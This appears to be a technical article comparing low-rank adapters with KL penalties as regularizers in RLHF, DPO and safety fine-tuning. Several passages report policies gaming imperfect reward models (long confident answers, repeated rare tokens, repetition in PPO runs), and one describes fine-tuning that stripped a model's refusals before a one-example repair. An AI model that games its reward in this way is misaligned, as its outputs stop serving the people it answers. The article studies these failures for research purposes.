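# Low-rank adapters as an implicit regularizer in alignment fine-tuning

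## What a low-rank adapter restricts and what a KL penalty restricts

A language model, also called a policy and written π, gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Alignment fine-tuning is further training, after the model has learned from a large body of text, that raises the probability of responses people judge helpful, honest or safe. The starting model already has most of the abilities its developers want, so they usually try to limit how much it changes. The standard tool is a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the model's outputs move away from the original ones. Many developers also train through a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that can alter the model only in a restricted way. Adapters became popular because they save memory, but since 2023 some researchers have argued that the restriction can also replace the penalty.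 A restriction like this, which favours some solutions without a term in the objective, is called an implicit regularizer.

The KL penalty penalizes changes in the model's outputs. The adapter allows only low-rank changes to the weights, but it does not limit the size of those changes.

### Fine-tuning methods and the reference policy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of written responses. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT uses the same loss as the first stage of training, but counts only the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, not the prompt.

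Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model that has gone through SFT. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, is trained on their choices to score responses. The policy, which is the model being trained, then generates responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well. This is on-policy training because the examples come from the current model. The two dominant algorithms are PPO and GRPO. PPO also trains a value model to predict the expected score, and reinforces responses that score higher than predicted. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so it needs no value model. When a task has checkable answers, as in mathematics, a program that checks them can replace the reward model.

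PPO and GRPO also limit policy changes through clipping. Once a token has become, say, 20 percent more likely than when the policy sampled it, making it even more likely doesn't improve the objective. Clipping limits single steps, but many small steps can still move a policy far from where it started. Lambert adds that clipping has no effect when developers take only one gradient step per batch of samples, as they often do with language models.

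Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs of responses but skips both the reward model and the sampling. For a prompt x with a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, it minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π0(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π0(y₂|x)] ),

where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both gains measured against π0. This π0 is the reference policy, the frozen model from which training starts. The constant β has the same role in DPO as in the penalty.

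### The penalty and its stopping point

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It has a direction, because the average can run over either distribution:

- reverse KL: KL(π‖π0) = average over responses from π of log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x)
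- forward KL: KL(π0‖π) = average over responses from π0 of log π0(y|x) − log π(y|x)

Reverse KL is large when the trained policy often gives responses that were improbable under π0, and forward KL is large when it rarely gives responses that π0 gave often. (Lambert also uses the two names for different quantities, the divergences from a target policy such as the distribution behind a fine-tuning dataset.) Policy drift is how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from π0's, measured by either divergence.

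RLHF normally uses the reverse direction. With R(x,y) for the reward, training maximizes

average of R(x,y) over responses from π − β KL(π‖π0).

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Both terms are averages over π, so they combine into one, and dividing by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of log[π/π0] − R/β. Now define a new policy

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

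where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimize then equals KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. The best policy under the penalty is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. A response with zero probability under π0 keeps zero probability.

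For example, a prompt might have two possible answers that each start at probability 0.5, with reward 1 for the better one and 0 for the other. With β = 0.5 the multipliers are e² ≈ 7.39 and 1, so π* puts 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88 on the better answer. The reverse KL at that point is 0.88 log(0.88/0.5) + 0.12 log(0.12/0.5) ≈ 0.33 nats. A policy that always gave the better answer would get the full reward of 1, but its KL would be log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so its objective would be 0.65, compared with 0.72 at π*.

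### Estimating the penalty from samples

With two answers the KL is an easy sum. A real model has far too many possible responses for that, so, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* explains, practitioners estimate it from samples, and the simplest estimate is so noisy that it can come out negative. Three formulas are in common use, and their names come from a blog post by an OpenAI co-founder, Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a response y sampled from π, let ρ = π0(y|x)/π(y|x). Then

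- k1 = −log ρ
- k2 = ½(log ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The average of k1 is exactly the reverse KL, but individual values vary widely. At π* in the example, k1 is 0.57 for the better answer and −1.43 for the other. k2 is never negative, but its average is 0.26 instead of the correct 0.33. k3 adds to k1 a term whose average is zero, so its average stays correct and no value is negative. Schulman compared the three on two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations were nearly equal, and the average of k2 was off by 25 percent.

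A good estimate of the KL can still make a poor loss. Training follows gradients, the directions in which a small weight change alters the objective fastest. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient that each formula produces. PPO subtracts k1 from the reward, which gives the correct reverse-KL gradient. Putting k1 directly into the loss instead gives a gradient that averages to zero, so it adds noise without pulling the policy toward π0. k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient on fresh samples, although it is a biased estimate of the KL. GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which makes the pull on each response proportional to 1 − ρ when it should be −log ρ. The two are close near the reference policy but diverge farther from it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that k3 in the loss follows, on average, the gradient of the forward KL.

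The choice changes where training settles. In the two-answer case, ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards, β = 0.5 gives the better answer a probability of 0.81 with k3 in the loss and 0.88 with the exact penalty. With β = 0.1, the relative gap in the worse answer's probability is wider, which matters when that answer is rare. The exact penalty leaves it about 1 chance in 22,000, and k3 in the loss leaves it about 1 in 21.

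In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, placing the k1 or k3 estimator in the reward or in the loss. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, became unstable with k1 in the loss, and collapsed with k3 in the reward. It was also stable with k3 in the loss, despite the biased gradient, but an unbiased gradient gave better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. A comparison between adapters and "the KL penalty" therefore depends on which penalty the experimenters used, and in GRPO experiments that is usually k3.

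### What an adapter allows

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave each such matrix W0 frozen and to train two thin matrices beside it:

W = W0 + (α/r)BA.

If W0 has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The inner dimension r is the adapter's rank, which developers set far below d and k. In the largest GPT-3 model, a 12,288 × 12,288 weight matrix has about 151 million entries, and a rank-8 adapter for it has 196,608. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, can change every weight in the model.

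A starts with random values and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the policy starts exactly at π0 and drift begins at zero, with or without a penalty. Only B changes on the first step, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor. The fixed scaling factor α/r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. Hu and colleagues remark that under Adam, the usual optimizer, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

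For an input vector h, a low-rank adapter adds (α/r)B(Ah) to the layer's output, which is a linear combination of the r columns of B. A rank-one adapter can therefore shift the output only along a single line, by an amount that varies with the input. If two prompts need shifts along different lines, a rank-one adapter cannot produce both, but a rank-two adapter can. This restriction loosens as r rises and disappears when r reaches the full rank of the weight matrix.

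The formula doesn't limit the size of the weight change. Multiplying B by a thousand, for example, leaves the rank the same. The size depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, α, and any penalties in the objective. In more than 3,000 experiments for *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), He, Ye and colleagues found that adapters are more sensitive to the learning rate than to their other settings, so a result credited to rank may be due to the learning rate.

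The two-answer case shows how little a rank limit may do. Suppose the model's last layer turns a vector h into two logits, the raw scores that determine the probabilities. A rank-one adapter can add s/2 to the first logit and subtract s/2 from the second, which widens the gap between them by s and brings the better answer to probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Without a penalty, the expected reward rises with s at the rate p(1 − p). That rate shrinks as p nears 1 but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing p upward and the KL approaches 0.69. With the penalty, the rate becomes p(1 − p)(1 − βs), which changes sign at s = 1/β. For β = 0.5, this sets a stopping point at s = 2, where p = 0.88. The rank limit sets no stopping point, so where a run without a penalty ends depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

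In this example, full fine-tuning of the layer would do no more than the rank-one adapter does, because the gradient for a single input h is already a rank-one matrix. The rank limit starts to matter when training covers many different prompts. It can then reduce drift indirectly, by preventing the model from obtaining rewards that require more independent changes than the adapter can make. How often this happens in alignment training is an empirical question.

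### Weight distance and drift

For small steps there is a formula that connects the two quantities. If Δθ is the change in all the trained weights, written as one long vector, then

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average over responses drawn from π0 of the gradient of log π(y|x) times its own transpose. It measures how much the output probabilities change when the weights move in each direction. Schulman states the relation for a family of divergences that includes both directions of KL, so forward and reverse KL agree for small steps.

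In the two-answer case, only the logit gap s changes, and F is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When s shifts by 1, the true reverse KL is 0.11 and the forward KL is 0.12, while the formula gives 0.125. The approximation fails badly for larger shifts, as the rows below show. Every row comes from a rank-one update.

| Logit shift s | Probability of better answer | Reverse KL (nats) | ½ΔθᵀFΔθ | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
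|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.65 | 3.1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.69 | 12.5 | 0.65 |

The formula also shows why the size of a weight change is an unreliable guide to drift. Two changes Δθ of equal length produce different amounts of drift when F is larger in the direction of one than in the direction of the other. Suppose the adapter in the example added s/2 to both logits instead of adding it to one and subtracting it from the other. The weight change would have the same length and rank, but the drift would be zero for any s, because the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits.

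In larger networks, too, the weights can change drastically while the function stays the same. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) gives the example of swapping hidden neurons within a layer. It also proves that if a network's outputs vary smoothly with its weights, the outputs can move no further than a constant times the distance the weights move. Limiting the length of Δθ would therefore limit changes in outputs, though loosely. Limiting its rank gives no such guarantee, because a low-rank update can be any length.

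*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) warns that the distance between two networks' weights need not have any relationship to how similarly the networks behave. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) tracked distance in weights and distance in outputs while a small network learned to classify photographs. A given weight change altered the outputs more early in training than it did later. Distance from the starting weights rose with distance from the starting outputs, but the ratio between them kept shifting. Between one pass through the data and the next, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of the run. These networks started from random weights and were very small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about fine-tuning a language model, but they show that the mismatch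 occurs in ordinary training as well as in constructed cases.

In an early experiment, the same authors compared limiting a network's outputs with limiting its weights. They trained a network on eight versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn and measured how much of its performance on the first it lost. Penalizing changes in the network's outputs on 1,024 stored examples worked better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes movement of each weight in proportion to its Fisher value, but not better than Synaptic Intelligence, another weight-based method. The result does not directly support adapters, because both weight-based methods limit how far weights move and a rank limit does not.

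The two restrictions also differ in which prompts they cover. RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's responses to the training prompts. A weight change that barely affects those responses adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if it alters how the model answers quite different questions. An adapter restricts the weights themselves, which the model uses for every prompt. This is the best reason to think that a rank limit might protect something the penalty misses. That possibility still needs testing, because a weight change within the rank limit can do as much harm on other prompts as one outside it.

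### Three meanings of "regularizes"

Shah and colleagues list three problems that the KL penalty is supposed to reduce: drift in the model's language, loss of earlier abilities, and over-optimization of the reward. A claim that adapters regularize training could mean that they reduce any of these problems, and evidence that they reduce one does not necessarily show that they reduce the others.

The narrowest claim is less drift, meaning a lower KL from π0 on a stated set of prompts. Anyone with both models can check this. The comparison has to hold reward constant, because a policy that has learned nothing also has no drift.

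Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the model had before fine-tuning, measured on tasks outside the training data. Drift and forgetting are separate measurements, although Lambert reports research in which drift on the new task closely predicted forgetting on old ones. Here too, a method can look good by learning little. Suppose an adapter scores 60 on the new task and keeps 95 percent of the model's old performance, while full fine-tuning scores 70 and keeps 90 percent. These results don't show which method is better, since full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate might also have scored 60 and kept 95 percent. A fair comparison uses each method's learning-forgetting frontier, which is the best retention it reaches at each level of new-task performance, over all its settings. An adapter forgets less for the same amount of learning only if its frontier lies above that of full fine-tuning.

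The third meaning concerns faulty rewards. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard against it can keep raising its score while its responses get worse. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because they happen to raise the score. He also reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. When they trained a policy against one of these models, its gains stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples.

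The penalty limits this kind of damage without detecting it. If the reward model in the two-answer case ranks the answers the wrong way round, training with β = 0.5 still stops when the policy gives the worse answer 88 percent of the time. A larger β would lower that figure, but it would hold back a policy trained on a correct reward just as much. When a program checks the answers, exploitation is less of a danger, and many developers now omit the penalty. According to Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the 2026 training recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 don't include one. In his own team's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero.

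A low-rank adapter could prevent a model from exploiting a faulty reward if the exploit required more independent weight changes than the adapter's rank allows. In the two-answer case, the exploit requires only one, so even a rank-1 adapter would allow it.

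## Intrinsic dimension and the first low-rank adapters, 2018 to 2021

The belief that fine-tuning needs only a few independent weight changes is older than low-rank adapters. Researchers first tested it on small image classifiers in 2018 and on pre-trained language models in 2020, and Hu and colleagues based LoRA on it in 2021. The models in these experiments are long out of date, but He and colleagues still use the idea to introduce LoRA in their 2026 review.

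### Training in a random subspace

To find out how many parameters a task really requires, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, replaced ordinary training with

θ = θ0 + Pz.

Here θ is the list of all D weights in the network and θ0 is its starting value. P is a fixed D × d matrix of random numbers, and training changes only z, a list of d numbers that starts at zero. (In this section d is the number of trainable numbers, not the height of a weight matrix.) The network therefore starts at θ0 and can move only in d random directions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with increasing values of d until good solutions appeared. The d at which they first appeared is the intrinsic dimension of the task for that network.

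"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" (Li et al., 2018) includes a toy problem with 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which a solution can move and remain a solution, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10. As expected, training in a random subspace first succeeded when the subspace had 10 dimensions.

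Real tasks rarely have exact solutions, so Li and colleagues counted a run as successful if it reached 90 percent of a fully trained network's performance. They also tried requiring full performance, but the results varied too much. Matching a well-tuned network could take nearly all D dimensions, while in other cases the restriction slightly improved performance and far fewer dimensions were enough.

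A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions to classify handwritten digits. Across twenty such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, required 9,000 dimensions, and a simulated walking task required 700. But 500,000 dimensions were too few for a network with 1.2 million weights to classify the large ImageNet photograph collection. When the researchers gave the digits random labels, which a network can only memorize, the intrinsic dimension rose from 750 to 190,000.

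That contrast suggests a small subspace might keep a network from memorizing noise. In their supplement, Li and colleagues call subspace training "implicit regularization" and compare it on CIFAR-10 with two standard remedies for overfitting: weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. With a well-chosen d, subspace training had a lower test loss than full training when those remedies were weak or absent. With a large d, subspace training also overfitted. Here "regularizes" has a fourth meaning, which is to narrow the gap between performance on training examples and on new examples of the same task. The networks started from random weights, so they had no earlier abilities to lose.

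### Why the starting point matters

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, explained why training in a random subspace can work. They considered the set of all weight settings with a loss below some target. A subspace through the starting point reaches this set only if one of its directions points at it. The chance of this depends on how large the set appears from the starting point. They compared it to the chance of seeing the moon when looking at a random spot in the sky, which would be higher if the moon were closer.

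For a bowl-shaped loss, they derive an approximate upper limit on the number of dimensions needed:

D − Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²).

R is the distance from the start to the bottom of the bowl, and rᵢ is how far the low-loss set extends along axis i. Suppose there are 1,000 weights, and the set extends 10 units along 900 axes and 0.1 along the other 100. The limit is about 550 dimensions when R is 10 and about 280 when R is 5. Larsen and colleagues saw the same effect in real networks, where a few steps of ordinary training before fixing the subspace lowered the number of dimensions the subspace needed.

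Pre-training probably helps for the same reason, by putting a model close to good solutions for many tasks.

### Parameter counts for language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pre-trained models, with θ0 as the pre-trained weights. The main obstacle was storing P. For RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, a P with 1,000 columns would fill 1.42 terabytes. They therefore used the Fastfood transform, which gets nearly the same effect from a chain of simple matrices without storing P. In a second version, they set aside one trainable number per layer as a scale factor, so that training could change some layers more than others.

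They tested two tasks. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether they are paraphrases. QQP poses a similar question about 363,000 pairs of questions. For each model and task they ran 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, with four learning rates each. The version with layer scales reached the 90 percent threshold at these dimensions:

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
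|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The threshold makes the MRPC figures look more impressive than they are. About two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 67 percent. Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large reaches about 91 percent, so the threshold is about 82 percent. Training 207 parameters therefore achieves roughly 60 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement over always answering "yes".

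Larger models generally needed fewer dimensions, but that comparison used published models that also differed in their training, because training a controlled series of sizes was too expensive. The evidence on pre-training is less confounded. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily as pre-training went on and stayed higher for the harder tasks.

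### The generalization bound

They also used intrinsic dimension to explain why a model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn from a few thousand examples without badly overfitting. Anyone with the pre-trained weights and the random seed for P can rebuild the fine-tuned model from the d numbers in z. If each number takes b bits, training can produce at most 2^(bd) different models. The shorter the list of possible models, the less likely it is that one of them fits m training examples by luck. With b fixed, the test error exceeds the training error by at most an amount of order

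√(d/m),

with high probability. The total number of weights does not appear.

The constants matter in practice. With 16 bits per number, the standard inequality for a finite list of models gives a gap of √(16 d ln 2 / 2m), ignoring a small term for the confidence level. For RoBERTa-Large, that is 0.11 on QQP, which is a real guarantee. On MRPC it is 0.56, which is useless because always answering "yes" is wrong only a third of the time. Later researchers tightened the method. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) credits Lotfi and colleagues with useful bounds for single prediction tasks in 2022 and for generative models in 2024.

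The bound covers only models trained inside the subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that nobody had proved ordinary training stays in such a space, although they thought experiments suggested it does. The bound also applies only to new examples of the same task, so a model could satisfy it on MRPC and still have lost every other ability.

### From few parameters to low rank

Hu and colleagues cite both studies and hypothesize that the weight change in fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank". This does not follow from the earlier results, because few parameters and low rank are different restrictions. An update along 207 dense random directions will almost always have full rank in every weight matrix, while an adapter has low rank but many more parameters.

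A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable parameters, or 0.4 percent as many. Even a rank-one adapter has 8,192 parameters, about forty times the 207 that sufficed for all of RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. With this many parameters, the generalization bound is weak. At 16 bits per parameter, it guarantees a gap below 0.5 for this single rank-8 adapter only once there are about 1.5 million training examples.

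Adapters also differ from random subspaces in that training chooses their directions, which is a large advantage. Larsen and colleagues built a subspace from the main directions of a full training run and needed 20 to 60 dimensions to reach full accuracy on their image tasks.

Hu and colleagues tested their hypothesis by varying the rank. On GPT-3, they put adapters on two matrices in each layer, the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism, through which the model combines information from different tokens. WikiSQL asks for database queries, and MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. The scores are percent correct:

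| Rank | WikiSQL | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.4 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 73.3 | 91.4 |
| 4 | 73.7 | 91.3 |
| 8 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| 64 | 73.5 | 91.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 73.8 | 89.5 |

Accuracy typically varied between runs by 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI, so rank made almost no difference. Even at rank one, the adapters had 4.7 million trainable parameters across 96 layers. When Hu and colleagues adapted only the query matrices, WikiSQL accuracy was lower at every rank, between 68.8 and 70.5. They did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and gave a task in a language the model had not seen in pre-training as a possible exception.

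A second test bears more directly on regularization. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to write restaurant descriptions from data. Validation loss fell from 1.23 at rank 1 to 1.16 at rank 16, stayed there up to rank 512, and was 1.17 at rank 1,024. The model's attention matrices are 1,024 wide, so the last setting doesn't limit the rank. If the limit had been preventing much overfitting, removing it should have raised the loss by more than 0.01. However, the adapters with a large r may still have learned low-rank updates. Hu and colleagues kept α constant, and He and colleagues cite later experiments in which a constant α led to low-rank solutions even when r was large.

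### What the adapters learned

Hu and colleagues then compared the directions that adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 had learned from the same model. They applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ordered by strength, to the A matrix of each adapter. They scored the overlap between the top i directions of one and the top j of the other as

φ = ‖UᵢᵀVⱼ‖² / min(i, j),

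where the columns of Uᵢ and Vⱼ are those directions and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that one set of directions contains the other, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The strongest directions of the two adapters overlapped by more than 0.5, and the rest overlapped little. Two rank-64 adapters trained from different random seeds also shared some directions. Hu and colleagues concluded that the top directions did most of the work and that the others might be mostly random noise from training.

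This is one reason to expect less drift from a small rank, since a rank-4 adapter cannot contain sixty noisy directions. However, its few directions can be very strong. In layer 48 of GPT-3, the rank-4 update to the query matrix had a norm of 6.91, compared with 3.57 for the rank-64 update and 61.95 for the original matrix.

Hu and colleagues measured how strongly W0 already acted along the directions of each update. For the rank-4 update, the norm of W0 projected onto those directions was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the four strongest directions of W0. The update therefore amplified features that were present in the model but weak. Its own norm was 6.91, so the amplification factor was 6.91/0.32 ≈ 21.5. At rank 64 the factor was 3.57/1.90 ≈ 1.9. These figures come from one layer, and Hu and colleagues did not measure drift, but they are hard to reconcile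 with the idea that a lower rank means a smaller change, since the rank-4 update had a larger norm than the rank-64 update despite acting in fewer directions.

Whether that protects the model's other behaviour depends on which prompts use those directions. If an input h has no component along any row of A, then Ah = 0 and the adapter does not change the layer's output for that input. For inputs that do have such components, the output can change a great deal.

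### Existence of a solution and distance from the start

The intrinsic-dimension experiments by Li and colleagues and Aghajanyan and colleagues show that a small subspace contains a good solution, but they do not show that the solution is near the starting model, because their measurements did not take distance into account. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions, at any distance, with probability one. They also prove that any bounded set of solutions has the full dimension D. If only solutions within a fixed distance of the pre-trained weights counted, no random plane of lower dimension would be certain to contain one. Araya and colleagues regard this as a side effect of demanding certainty and suggest definitions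 that tolerate some failures.

In the ten-sums problem, restricting training to few dimensions increases the distance the numbers move. Gradient descent on all 1,000 numbers ends at the nearest solution. In a random subspace of d dimensions, it ends at the nearest solution in that subspace, and for d above 11 the squared distance is on average (1,000 − 11)/(d − 11) times as large. Training in 20 dimensions typically moves the numbers about ten times as far as full training would, and training in 110 dimensions moves them about three times as far.

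The extra movement can damage an old ability. Suppose the ability depended on the difference between the first 50 and the last 50 numbers in a group. Full training adds the same amount to every number in the group, so the difference stays the same, but training in a random subspace adds unequal amounts and changes it. Fewer trainable dimensions therefore do not necessarily mean less change. The example does not prove that adapters forget more, because an adapter can learn better directions than random ones.

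But as the two-answer case showed, a larger weight change need not mean more drift. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), safety training with LoRA changed the weights more than the other methods did but shifted the model's internal activations less on harmless prompts. The paper attributes this to the update having little overlap with the main directions of the original weights. This is evidence that LoRA can partly protect ordinary behaviour, but it comes from an experiment on safety training, not from the parameter counts of 2018 to 2021.

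Those counts also don't show that full fine-tuning produces low-rank updates when its rank is unconstrained. Whether it does seems to depend on the training method. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a rank-one part of the full update accounted for nearly all the gains in reasoning after reinforcement learning, but that supervised fine-tuning needed more directions.

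### Preference and safety training

Nobody appears to have published a sweep of d for preference or safety training like the one Aghajanyan and colleagues ran for classification. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train adapters smaller than rank one on mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with only 13 trained parameters. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. Those problems have checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to human preferences.

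*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on safety, and it measures the rank of gradients. The researchers first damaged several models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. This raised the share of malicious requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 1.5 to 95.5 percent. They then fine-tuned it for ten passes on a single refusal example, and the share fell to zero. The same repair lowered the share for a Mistral model from 98.5 to 16.4 percent, below its original 23.6 percent.

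Zhang and colleagues attribute the quick repair to the structure of the safety gradient, which they found to be concentrated in a few directions. A low-rank gradient is weaker evidence than a low intrinsic dimension, because it describes only the first step of training and because the gradient from one short exchange cannot have a rank higher than the number of tokens in it. Zhang and colleagues also found that the main safety directions were nearly opposite to those of the harmful training. If so, the harmful change is also concentrated in a few directions, and a low-rank adapter could make it as easily as undo it.

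## RLHF with adapters and no KL penalty, 2023

Researchers began using low-rank adapters in RLHF in 2023, mainly because PPO needs a lot of memory. That September, a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst trained an adapter with PPO, removed the KL penalty and saw no drop in quality. They suggested that the adapter was already keeping the policy close to π0. This is the earliest clear statement of the idea that an adapter can replace the penalty. Whether the idea is right depends partly on what the penalty does in ordinary RLHF.

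### Why RLHF carried a penalty

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, gives several reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty keeps responses varied and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are still valid. In tasks where people judged only style, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

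*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the KL penalty in Bayesian terms. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, where π0 is the prior and exp(R/β) is the evidence. Without the penalty there is no prior, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which is fine only if the reward model is exactly right.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is trained hard against an imperfect reward model. They needed far more judgments than they could buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90 percent of those labels. They then trained policies with PPO against a proxy and tracked both the proxy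 and gold scores. The proxy score went up, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

With d for the square root of KL(π‖π0), the gain in gold score closely followed

R = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The slope is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), which is the peak. R is back at zero when d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far out. A policy whose KL is e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL at the peak has therefore lost everything it gained. The same curve also fits models trained with DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Those methods have no separate reward model, so doing without one does not avoid the problem.

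### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. When a penalized and an unpenalized policy had drifted equally far, as measured by KL, the penalized one had a higher proxy score but the same gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, which they liken to early stopping, or ending a run before it starts to do harm. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training.

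In the two-answer case, early stopping can exactly reproduce the effect of a KL penalty. Training with β = 0.5 converges to a logit gap of s = 2. An unpenalized run passes through the same gap, and stopping it there gives the same policy. With many prompts the match may not be exact, because a penalty can hold the policy back more on some prompts than on others.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their other PPO experiments because it only widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. PPO's clipping still slowed the policy's drift in those runs. Clipping seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

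These policies had no adapters, so PPO could already reach its best true reward without a KL penalty or a rank limit, as long as training stopped early enough. A successful run with an adapter and no penalty is therefore weak evidence that the adapter helped, unless the same run fails without it.

### Early adapters in PPO

PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that full fine-tuning of LLaMA 7B, Meta's open model with 7 billion parameters, would take 220 gigabytes. They needed 68 gigabytes with adapters of rank 128 on every linear layer of the policy and the value model. They kept the KL penalty, at β = 0.02.

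Because W0 never changes, they recovered π0 by switching the adapter off instead of storing a second copy. Doing this for both the policy and the value model saved about 20 percent of the memory. It also weakens one practical reason for dropping the KL penalty, which is that an unpenalized run doesn't need a reference policy in memory. With an adapter, the reference policy takes up no extra memory, so dropping the penalty saves only the computation of each response's probability under π0.

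Across four datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO models won 50.7 percent of comparisons on average, and the SFT models they started from won 48.6 percent. But on questions from the StackExchange websites, PPO lowered the win rate from 51.7 to 49.4 percent. The policy learned to repeat its answers even with both the adapter and the penalty in place, and several attempts to prevent this failed. A variant with the same rank and the same β did not learn to repeat itself. Its reward model came from a network trained jointly to write responses and score them, and Santacroce and colleagues think better reward models may explain why this variant did better overall.

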